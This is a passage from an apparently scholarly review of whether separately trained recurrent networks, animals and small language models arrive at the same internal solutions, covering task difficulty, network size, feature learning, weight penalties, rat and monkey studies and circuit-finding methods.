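- For weights, they took the distance between two recurrent weight matrices after renumbering one network's units to bring the matrices as close together as possible.

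The measure of behaviour compares only the size of the networks' errors, so it can miss differences in the kind of error. If Set comes late in the interval task, a loop network might produce one Go at the wrong time after Set, while a shared-path network might produce one Go before Set. Both would be wrong on ten steps, five where Go is missing and five where it is misplaced, so the measure would show no difference between them.

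Networks that stop at the same threshold still end with slightly different losses, which could affect the comparison. Within each condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was between 1% and 18% of its mean. The mean was less than 2% of the loss before training, so the absolute differences were tiny. They did not consistently rise or fall with any of the four factors. On the sine-wave task, the standard deviation rose from 3.5% to 11.7% of the mean as feature learning became stronger, while the dynamics became more alike, so differences in final loss can't explain that similarity. They are harder to rule out as a contributor to the variation in behaviour and weights, which increased at the same time.

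### Harder tasks and the contravariance principle

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two of them are more likely to be alike. The first claim is almost a tautology. Any recurrent weights that can store three bits can also store two if one channel goes unused, so the three-bit task can't have more solutions than the two-bit task.

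A harder task can rule out some solutions and still leave the remaining ones further apart on average. For example, three solutions at positions 0, 5 and 10 on a line are about 6.7 apart on average. If a harder version of the task rules out the one at 5, the average distance rises to 10. Training also favours some solutions over others, so we need experiments to find out whether harder tasks make trained networks more alike.

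Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels, so that a network had to store more bits or produce more sine waves at once. For path integration, they increased the number of dimensions from two to three. On all four tasks, the networks' dynamics and their losses on longer trials became more alike, while their weights differed more. Lengthening the delay in delayed discrimination had the same effects.

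The researchers varied the delay only in delayed discrimination because the other three tasks need little memory. They measured memory demand as the fewest recent input steps that a small feedforward network needs, along with the current target output, to predict the next target output. Flip-flop memory and path integration need one step, sine-wave generation needs two, and delayed discrimination needs 25. In the first three tasks, then, the current target output contains nearly everything the network has to remember. By the same measure, interval reproduction would need about 100 steps, because Go can come 100 steps after Ready and the target output doesn't change in between.

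Turner and colleagues conjectured that tasks of this kind leave less room for different solutions. Huang and colleagues came close to testing this in delayed discrimination, when they added a second output that had to report the size of the difference between the two pulses as well as its sign. The networks formed additional line attractors, and their dynamics and behaviour became more alike, which is consistent with the conjecture. But the extra output also required the networks to remember more, and it could not be informative during the delay, before the second pulse had arrived.

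The trends in dynamics and weights also held in two further tests. One tested all four factors in networks trained to predict the next state of a chaotic system, and the other varied the difficulty of the sine-wave task for GRU networks. The trend in dynamics appeared in DSA, which compares how activity changes over time, but SVCCA, which compares the shape of the activity, showed no consistent trend with any of the factors.

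Huang and colleagues estimated a noise floor for the DSA distances by comparing each network with itself. On average it was about a tenth of the distance between networks, so the differences between networks are real. But the floor was also lower for the hardest version of each task than for the easiest, falling from 0.023–0.037 to 0.010–0.018 for path integration. The harder versions may allow a more precise estimate of each network's dynamics. However, if they tend to make all DSA distances smaller, some of the apparent agreement between networks is only a change of scale.

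### Why the weights move apart

Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks have solutions further apart in weight space, and that training has to move the weights further to reach them. They confirmed that networks' weights changed more on harder tasks. Larger weight changes alone can leave two networks further apart. If two networks start 10 units apart and each moves 3 units in an unrelated direction, they end about 10.9 units apart. If each moves 10 units, they end about 17.3 units apart.

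*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers another explanation. Many sets of weights can perform the same computation, because one can renumber or rescale units or add redundant ones. Renumbering can't be the whole explanation, since the distance already allows for it, and rescaling a tanh unit generally changes what it computes. But the distance doesn't allow for changes of sign. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), one can reverse a unit's activity and adjust the signs of its connections without affecting the output. A network of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ such versions, and the distance treats most of them as different.

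Renumbering the units may also align networks less well on harder tasks. If training strengthens the weights along a single direction of phase space, one number describes each unit's part in that direction, and sorting the units by that number nearly aligns two networks. With three directions, each unit has three numbers, and no single order sorts the units by all of them. The measured distance between networks could then grow with the number of channels even if every network handles each channel the same way.

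Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version of the contravariance principle for feedforward networks. If a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity into another's in two neighbouring layers, some individual units must also match, up to a rescaling. At least as many units must match as the number of nonlinear units the task requires in that layer. For example, if a layer has 128 units and the task requires 32, the guarantee covers a quarter of them. Under stronger conditions, including that no layer has redundant units, a match at the output guarantees a match in the earlier layers.

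They expect similar ideas to apply to recurrent networks, which their main theorems do not cover. The loop and shared-path networks give the same output on every trained trial but differ internally, so a recurrent version of the theorems would need conditions that exclude such cases.

### Stronger feature learning

A network can sometimes solve a task by making small adjustments to the random features it starts with, which is called lazy learning. In feature learning, training reshapes the network's internal activity to suit the task. Harder tasks lead to more feature learning because random features are less likely to be good enough, so Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of feature learning separately from task difficulty.

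To do this, they divided the output by a number γ and multiplied the learning rate by it:

output = (1/(γN)) w·tanh(h)

Here N is the number of units. With a larger γ, the same activity produces a smaller output, so the activity has to change more to reach the target. This effect was checked by measuring the distance between the starting and final weights, and the kernel alignment. Kernel alignment compares how a small weight change would affect the outputs before and after training. It is 1 if this pattern stays the same and falls as training changes it. Larger values of γ moved the weights further and lowered the alignment.

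Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike. Huang and colleagues propose that these networks converge on similar features suited to the task, while lazy networks keep the random features set by their seeds. However, the weights of lazy networks differed less from one network to another, because they changed less during training.

Stronger feature learning made behaviour on longer trials more varied, the opposite of the effect of harder tasks. The average loss on these trials also rose in every task except flip-flop memory, which suggests that the networks were overfitting to the trained trials. Although harder tasks increase feature learning, that alone can't explain their effect on behaviour. Networks with similar dynamics on trained trials can still extrapolate differently, and extrapolation is one of the two things that Turner and colleagues use to tell solutions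 apart.

### More units

Comparing networks of different sizes is difficult because larger networks usually learn more lazily. When more units contribute to the output, each weight can change less and still produce the same total change in the output. Lazy learning makes dynamics more varied, so it could hide any tendency of larger networks to learn similar dynamics.

Huang and colleagues used maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the starting weights, the output and the learning rate to the size of the network. This keeps the amount of feature learning about the same in networks of 64, 128 and 256 units when γ is fixed. Kernel alignment changed by less than 0.1 between sizes on every task except delayed discrimination, where the larger networks were slightly lazier. Lazier learning should have made their dynamics more varied, but the dynamics were more alike, which supports the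 view that size itself has an effect.

With this control, larger networks were more alike at all three levels on all four tasks. A finer series of network sizes, from 32 to 512 units, showed the same trend in dynamics and weights for three-bit flip-flop memory. Without the control, the trend held on most tasks but reversed for the dynamics in flip-flop memory, where the widest networks learned much more lazily.

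Larger networks may agree more because their extra weights help gradient descent get past saddle points, where training can otherwise stall. Self-averaging may also contribute. The average of many random numbers varies less than the average of a few, so the combined effect of the random starting weights depends less on the seed in a large network. If the random numbers are independent, going from 64 to 256 units halves this variation.

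The result for weights is less convincing than the other two because Huang and colleagues compare networks of different sizes by dividing the distance between two weight matrices by the number of weights. The distance between two random matrices grows more slowly than the number of weights, so this ratio falls with size even before training. Going from 64 to 256 units would at least halve it with either of their two ways of drawing starting weights. Comparing the trained networks with untrained ones of the same size would show how much agreement training adds.

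### Penalties on weights, and noise

Huang and colleagues also added one of two penalties to the loss. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it drives many of them to zero. The low-rank penalty is the sum of the recurrent matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. This penalty leaves only a few strong directions. Both penalties made networks agree more in dynamics, behaviour and weights on all four tasks. The proposed reason is that they remove features the task doesn't need, which would otherwise differ from seed to seed.

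The penalties also shrink the weights, which reduces the measured distance between networks. Halving every weight in two networks halves the distance between them, even though their patterns of connections remain just as different. Smaller weights can't explain the agreement in behaviour in the same way.

Other penalties may not have this effect. In the linear memory task of Qian and Pehlevan, a penalty on activity alone disfavors the usual steady memory, but at least two designs, a chain of directions and a high-dimensional oscillation, still come within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum.

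Noise within the network can also narrow the range of solutions. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, extend the linear integration theory of Bordelon and colleagues, in which the seed determines the direction along which the weights grow. They add noise that can be stronger in some directions of phase space than in others. If s is the noise level in a direction, γ the leak and c\* the required rate of forgetting, small weights along that direction grow at the rate

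λ = −s/(4γ) + √(s²/(16γ²) + 1/(c\* + γ)²)

This leaves out any penalty on the weights, and γ here is unrelated to the strength of feature learning. With γ = 1 and c\* = 0.2, the weights grow at a rate of 0.62 for a noise level of 1 and 0.47 for a noise level of 2. After 20 units of training time, weights that started equal are about 19 times larger in the direction with less noise. Networks with different seeds therefore tend to align with that same direction. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the direction they align with still depends on the seed.

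When noise is very strong and the size of the weights is limited, the best a network can do is produce no output at all. The 3,400-network study, in which Rajan also took part, did not include the strength of internal noise among its four factors.

### Vanilla, GRU and LSTM networks

The 3,400 networks were all vanilla except those in the small GRU test. Turner and colleagues also applied their graph method to GRU and LSTM networks trained on interval reproduction. Some solution types appeared in all three architectures, but their frequencies differed. The five most common types accounted for 87% of both the GRU and the LSTM networks, while four types covered 93% of the vanilla networks.

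According to the main text, none of the 400 vanilla networks learned the solution most common among GRU networks, although a figure caption describes it as rare in vanilla networks. If 1% of vanilla networks learned this solution, a sample of 400 would have only about a 2% chance of containing none. Vanilla networks therefore learn it very rarely, if at all.

Turner and colleagues don't explain this preference, but the GRU's update rule suggests a possible reason:

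h(t) = (1 − z) n + z h(t−1)

Each unit has a gate z, between 0 and 1, that sets how much of its previous activity the unit keeps, and n is its newly computed activity. If z stays at 0.98 and n is zero, the activity takes 34 steps to fall by half, about the length of a typical trained interval. A vanilla network can change this slowly only if its recurrent weights are tuned for it, so gates could make some timing mechanisms much easier to learn.

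These results limit what we can conclude from the 2019 comparison by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, in which architecture had little effect on the arrangement of fixed points. When several kinds of dynamics can solve a task, architecture can change which kind is most common.

### From average distances to solution types

None of the 3,400 networks learned interval reproduction. The average distance between networks also does not show how many types of solution there are. Suppose 50 networks fall into two types, with a distance of 0.1 between networks of the same type and 1 between networks of different types. If each type has 25 networks, the average distance is 0.56. If one type has 45 networks and the other has 5, the average falls to 0.27, even though there are still two types. A population with no separate types could have the same average.

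A fall in the average could therefore mean that a type has disappeared, that one type has become more dominant, or that networks of the same type have become more similar. Huang and colleagues plot the distances between networks on a plane, where distinct groups might be visible, but they don't count types. They leave tasks with several qualitatively distinct solutions to future work.

Delayed discrimination may already be such a task. Huang and colleagues say their networks hold the first pulse at fixed points. Turner and colleagues, using smaller networks and a much stricter error threshold, found at least twelve types on their version of the task, including some that use limit cycles. Sorting Huang and colleagues' larger networks with the graph method would show whether some of them also use limit cycles.

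Some evidence suggests that greater difficulty can reduce the number of types as well as the average distance. In the delayed-response networks of Kurtkaya and colleagues, slow points disappeared at longer delays, apparently because they became harder to train, even though they remained solutions. Harder training could therefore produce the agreement that the contravariance principle attributes to a smaller set of solutions.

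One could vary the same four factors for interval reproduction and count the types in each condition. The 400 vanilla networks already come in four sizes, so comparing the counts for 20 and 50 units would be an easy first step. However, Turner and colleagues did not control feature learning, so a difference between those counts could come from either size or lazier training.

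## What performance and activity in training reveal about the algorithm

Someone who has trained a network to low error on interval reproduction knows what it outputs on the trained trials. They do not yet know how the network keeps time, for the following reason:

1. The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the trained inputs.
2. Networks with different dynamics can produce the same outputs on those inputs.
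3. Therefore, a low loss cannot identify a network's dynamics.

This is a case of underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several explanations. The conclusion follows from the premises, so any weakness must be in the premises or in how people interpret the conclusion.

### How well the premises hold

In the interval study, two networks with identical outputs must have the same loss, because the loss was the plain mean squared error. If the loss also includes a penalty on weights or activity, their losses can differ. Such a penalty makes some solutions more likely, but the loss value alone still isn't enough to tell which one a network has learned.

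Networks can perform the same task with different dynamics. For example, the two-neuron task has exact solutions that spiral inwards and others that spiral outwards. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for noisy networks of on-off units. For any recurrent network and any chosen delay between input and output, a network without feedback loops can produce outputs with exactly the same probabilities at that delay.

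In a study by He and colleagues, 30 small GRU networks all learned to report with 100% accuracy whether a binary sequence had so far contained an odd number of ones. To find the units that held the answer, the researchers ran each network on two sequences, copied some units' activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest group for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts can exaggerate the differences, because the threshold separates a pair of units that works 91% of the time from one that works 89% of the time. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* cites a clearer difference between networks trained on a working-memory task, some of which stored information in the phase of an oscillation and others in firing rates.

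Trained networks usually match each other only approximately, so the interval networks' outputs could still have differed slightly when training stopped. These small errors might in principle reveal a network's type, but Turner and colleagues treated the outputs as identical and did not check.

A low loss still gives some information about the dynamics. For instance, it rules out a perfect loop that takes fewer than 30 steps to complete. Someone who knows the training settings can also infer from earlier studies that a vanilla network that has learned interval reproduction probably belongs to one of the four common types. The loss alone could not support this inference, which relies on the dynamics of 400 other networks.

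### Are differences outside training differences of algorithm?

Even if the argument is correct, it may not matter. Two networks that agree on every trained trial and differ only on unfamiliar ones may use the same algorithm and fail in different ways outside the range where it works.

This does not apply to the loop and shared-path networks, whose states follow different paths on the trained trials. It is also doubtful in general, because an algorithm specifies what to do in situations that have not yet come up. Suppose one program doubles a number by adding it to itself, and another looks up the answer in a table that ends at 50, so they give the same answers up to 50. If they counted as the same algorithm until someone entered 51, the algorithm would depend on what people happened to type. Entering 51 quickly reveals a difference in how the programs already worked.

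The objection is stronger when the internal difference also lies outside the task, as with the two interval types that differ only after Go.

### Predicting the type from activity

Activity recorded during the trained trials contains more information than the outputs. To find out how much more, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each network's solution type, as defined by its graph, from features of this activity. For interval reproduction, they used only the silent stretches and measured:

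- the path from Ready to Set: its smallest and largest curvature, its final speed, and the ratio of its initial speed to its final speed
- the paths from Set to Go: how widely they are spread at the start and at the end, compared with the length of the longest one, and how their length changes with the interval
- the relation between the two periods: the correlation and angle between their paths, the ratio of their speeds, and the width of the gap between them

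The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Turner and colleagues trained it on a random 90% of the networks, tested it on the other 10%, and averaged the results over 50 such splits. They report its success as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of networks that the classifier gets right, and p_e is the share it would get right on average by shuffling its predictions among the networks at random. A perfect classifier has a kappa of 1, and random assignment gives 0 on average. The correction is important when most networks belong to one type. If 60% do, a classifier that always predicts that type is right 60% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

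| Task | Networks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed discrimination | Vanilla | 0.46 |
| Interval discrimination | Vanilla | 0.45 |
| Interval reproduction | GRU | 0.61 |

The classifier achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. It also did better than chance on the vanilla networks for interval reproduction, although it confused the two types that differ only after Go.

On interval discrimination, the classifier could distinguish solutions with limit cycles from those without. Kappa can be low despite this because it counts all errors equally. Suppose there are four equally common types, two with limit cycles and two without. A classifier that always identifies correctly whether a solution has a limit cycle, but guesses between the two remaining types, has a kappa of only 0.33.

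Turner and colleagues chose their features by hand, so better ones might raise these values. But the method might do worse in an animal experiment. The classifier learned from hundreds of networks whose types were known from very long simulations. Nobody has such labels for animals, so an experimenter would have to use a classifier trained on artificial networks and assume that the animal's solution is one that those networks found.

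Even a perfect record of activity on the trained trials can leave the dynamics open. Suppose that the state stays within a flat subspace of phase space during these trials, and let u be a direction at right angles to that subspace. For any number a, one can replace the weights W with

W + a u uᵀ

without changing the activity on any trained trial, because uᵀh is zero at every state the network visits. But the change affects what happens if something pushes the state along u. The push might die out for one value of a and grow for another. Real activity fits such a subspace only approximately, which limits the possible changes, but directions that the activity barely explores remain poorly constrained.

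### What further tests add

The table lists types of evidence roughly in order of how much they reveal about a network's dynamics.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on trained trials | Rules out networks that fail the task | Which working solution the network uses |
| Activity on trained trials | The path the state follows | What happens later or away from the path |
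| Extrapolation tests | Responses to late, missing or stronger inputs | Which internal path produces the response |
| Disturbances of the state | Dynamics around the path, and which activity affects the output | Regions the disturbances don't reach |
| All the weights | Any of these tests, as often as needed | How best to describe the dynamics |

Activity and extrapolation tests complement each other, so their order is debatable. An early Go, for example, doesn't show whether the network follows the same path after Set.

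He and colleagues give a formula for how much a test can establish. Let D\* be the information per trial that distinguishes a network from the most similar network for which a claim is false, using the best available experiment. To establish the claim with at most a probability α of error takes an average of at least

log(1/α) / D\*

trials. If a loop network and a shared-path network give identical outputs on the trained trials, D\* is zero for the claim that a network uses a loop. No number of trained trials can then establish the claim from outputs alone. Withholding Set once would distinguish the two idealised clocks, since they have no noise.

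Internal recordings can also distinguish between networks whose outputs are identical. He and colleagues compared a recurrent network of four noisy units with a chain in which each unit copies the one before. The two produced identical outputs at the chosen delay. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

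Recordings that leave out some of a network's units can miss differences between networks, no matter how long the recordings run. In one family of five-unit networks with two unrecorded units, the recordings depended only on the product of two numbers that measure how reliably those two units compute. A network with values of 0.8 and 0.4 would therefore look the same as one with 0.64 and 0.5, because both pairs multiply to 0.32. Directly setting one of the unrecorded units once was enough to tell such networks apart.

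Disturbances can also expose a model that reproduces activity through the wrong mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to activity from a simulated zebrafish circuit whose true wiring was known. One model relied on feedback within a group of neurons that, in the true circuit, depends on input from another group. When pushed to an extreme state, this model oscillated and decayed at the wrong rates. A second model was told which connections existed between the two groups, but not their strengths. It recovered the pattern of strengths and closely matched the circuit's response to the push. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) similarly warns that, for models trained on a simulated nerve cell's current and voltage, recovering the cell's hidden states does not guarantee recovering the mechanism.

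A brain's wiring diagram is much less informative than the full set of weights in an artificial network. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work in which a wiring diagram alone is often consistent with many different dynamics, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can identify the correct one.

### Equally accurate rats

The variables used to describe a network can also determine which mechanisms an analysis can find. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan and colleagues trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses. Each pulse came from the left or right and had a high or low pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn towards the side with more pulses. In others, it had to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low. So in each block, it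 had to add up one kind of evidence and ignore the other.

The theory assumes that a line attractor stores the running total. A pulse pushes the state by an input vector i, and the state then settles back onto the line. The distance it has moved along the line is s·i, where the selection vector s depends on the dynamics around the line. A pulse must have a larger effect when it is relevant than when it is not. If Δ is the difference between the two contexts and a bar marks their average,

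Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

The context can therefore change the input, the dynamics or both. A change of input along the line takes effect immediately, while a change of input at right angles to it, or a change in the dynamics, takes effect only as the state settles.

An influential earlier analysis by Mante and colleagues concluded that networks trained on a similar task solve it by changing the dynamics. It described each unit by its total input before the squashing function. In those variables, a pulse adds the same vector in both contexts, so Δi is zero and the analysis can't detect a change of input. Pagan and colleagues instead described each unit by its activity after the squashing function. A pulse's effect then depends on the function's slope, which the context can change. With tanh, the slope is 1 when a unit's activity is 0, but only 0.19 when it is 0.9.

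When the team analysed 1,000 trained networks in the new variables, most still relied mainly on a change in the dynamics. But the theory also let the researchers build networks that used any mixture of the three mechanisms. All these networks could perform the task, and their average trajectories all resembled the animal recordings. They could be told apart only by how their response to a single pulse developed over time.

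The variables chosen to describe a network determine how much of the context's effect counts as a change of input, though they don't alter what the network does. A claim that a network changes its dynamics rather than its inputs is therefore incomplete unless the variables are specified.

The seven rats with neural recordings differed considerably in how quickly context affected the response to a pulse, and in some rats this speed also differed between location and pitch. The theory predicts a matching difference in behaviour. Context should affect the influence of late pulses as much as that of early ones if it acts immediately, but should have little effect on pulses that arrive just before the decision if it acts gradually. The neural and behavioural measures were negatively correlated, as the theory predicts (r = −0.73), although they came from separate halves of the stimulus. The measures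 cannot yet show whether a gradual effect comes from the inputs or the dynamics.

Measures of behaviour other than accuracy can therefore reveal something about mechanism. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) provides another example. Two monkeys followed a rule for repeating or switching their last choice, with the same high accuracy. Activity in one monkey's prefrontal cortex mainly grouped the visual cues by shape, while activity in the other's grouped them by the rule they signalled. This led the researchers to re-examine the monkeys' reaction times, and they found a corresponding difference. Recurrent networks that performed equally well also differed in this way, depending on how quickly they had learned. Two monkeys are too few to show how common either strategy is.

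### Similar activity across animals

Recordings from areas that control movement seem to suggest that animals are much more alike. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys that reached for one of eight targets. They reduced each session to ten principal components and aligned sessions from different monkeys with canonical correlation analysis, the method behind SVCCA. Across 126 pairs of sessions from three monkeys, the aligned activity was almost as strongly correlated as activity from two sets of trials in the same session. A decoder trained on one monkey predicted a second monkey's hand movements nearly as well as a decoder trained on the second monkey.

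Safaie and colleagues found similar, though weaker, agreement among four mice. To test whether similar behaviour was enough to explain the agreement, they trained recurrent networks on the reaching task with a penalty for having the same activity as ordinary networks. The penalised networks produced similar movements, but their activity was less similar. They therefore attribute the agreement among animals to brain organisation shared within a species.

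This does not contradict the results in rats, because reaching requires a particular movement at each moment, whereas the rats gave a single answer at the end of each trial. Turner and colleagues proposed a similar contrast to explain why networks agree more on some tasks than on others. Safaie and colleagues also expect less agreement in areas such as the frontal cortex, because animals may use different strategies for the same cognitive task.

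The measures also differ. Canonical correlation compares only the shape of activity, and the ten components captured only about 60% of the variance. The networks that Pagan and colleagues constructed had similar average trajectories despite different mechanisms, so the same could be true of the monkeys. One could test this by disturbing the monkeys' neural activity or measuring its response to brief inputs, as in the rats.

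### Can one network have several explanations?

Even complete knowledge of a network may not lead to a single explanation of it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks into understandable algorithms, have tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a feedforward network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR perfectly alone. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For each of two candidate algorithms, they also looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that the algorithm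 predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The totals are high partly because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so an incorrect explanation has few chances to fail.

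The parallel with the interval study is limited, because Méloux and colleagues find many explanations of one network, whereas Turner and colleagues find different networks that perform one task. Anyone with the weights can check whether a particular network has a limit cycle or produces Go without Set. Even so, the same dynamics can have more than one description. For example, counting up from 0 and counting down from 50 both describe the idealised shared-path network, and they are the same rule with different labels. Some of the explanations of the XOR network conflict more seriously, because they involve different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

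Comparisons of separately trained language models are closer to the interval study. These models contain many attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the words before it. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 small models of each design from different random seeds, and matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another model. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.7 in layer 5. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the heads more alike across models. The residual stream, the running total to which every head adds its output, varied much less than the heads did.

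Different components can also carry out the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups consistently learned one algorithm, but used representations that depended on the seed. This resembles the 2019 comparison by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, in which networks had similar fixed points but differently shaped activity.

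Networks that seem to use different algorithms can also turn out to use the same one when described better. Earlier work found that networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) used different algorithms, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, these networks all share one geometry. A new description might likewise combine some of the interval study's types, but it could not combine the loop and shared-path networks with each other, because their outputs differ when Set is missing.

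### What a study should report

Turner and colleagues argue that every study that models neural circuits should state what it counts as the same solution. Researchers can mean several things when they say that they have found "the" algorithm for a task, and each requires different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| This network uses a loop | Long runs, unfamiliar inputs and disturbances of this network |
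| Networks trained this way use loops | The same tests on many seeds, with counts of every type and of failed runs |
| The task requires a loop | A proof, or a determined search for alternatives that finds none |
| Animals use a loop | Predictions that distinguish loops from the alternatives, tested in individual animals |

Many studies have evidence about only a single network. *Position* (2026) points out that when researchers find a circuit in one language model, they typically don't know whether it exists in a larger model, with another seed or at an earlier stage of training. The number of seeds limits how general a claim can be. If all 20 networks in a study use a loop, at 95% confidence up to 14% of networks trained the same way could still use something else. If all 400 networks in a study use a loop, the limit is 0.7%.

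A study should also report its training settings, including the stopping rule and any silence the task requires after the response, since both can affect which dynamics the networks appear to have learned. Ordinary training explores too few solutions to support a claim about the task itself. Penalizing similarity, as Qian and Pehlevan did, or constructing networks by hand can reveal solutions that ordinary training rarely finds.

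Readers also need to know the thresholds and variables behind the analysis, and whether other reasonable choices give the same result. A study by He and colleagues examined five language models that differed only in their seed. With a threshold of 90%, every model needed two attention heads to carry the answer in a grammar task, but with a threshold of 95%, some needed three. Variation between runs of the analysis method could also be mistaken for differences between networks unless it is measured. *Certified Circuits* (2026) measured it by running its circuit-finding method 40 times with different seeds for each of 100 image classes, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 97% on average.

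Small samples make it easy to accept false claims. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts, they would have accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and still 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. For their main tests, they therefore wrote down each claim in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected it to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and for 89% of these, the number of interventions needed fell within the predicted range.

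The same approach would work for interval reproduction. Researchers could use activity on the trained trials to predict which networks will produce an early Go, publish the predictions, and only then run the networks without Set.
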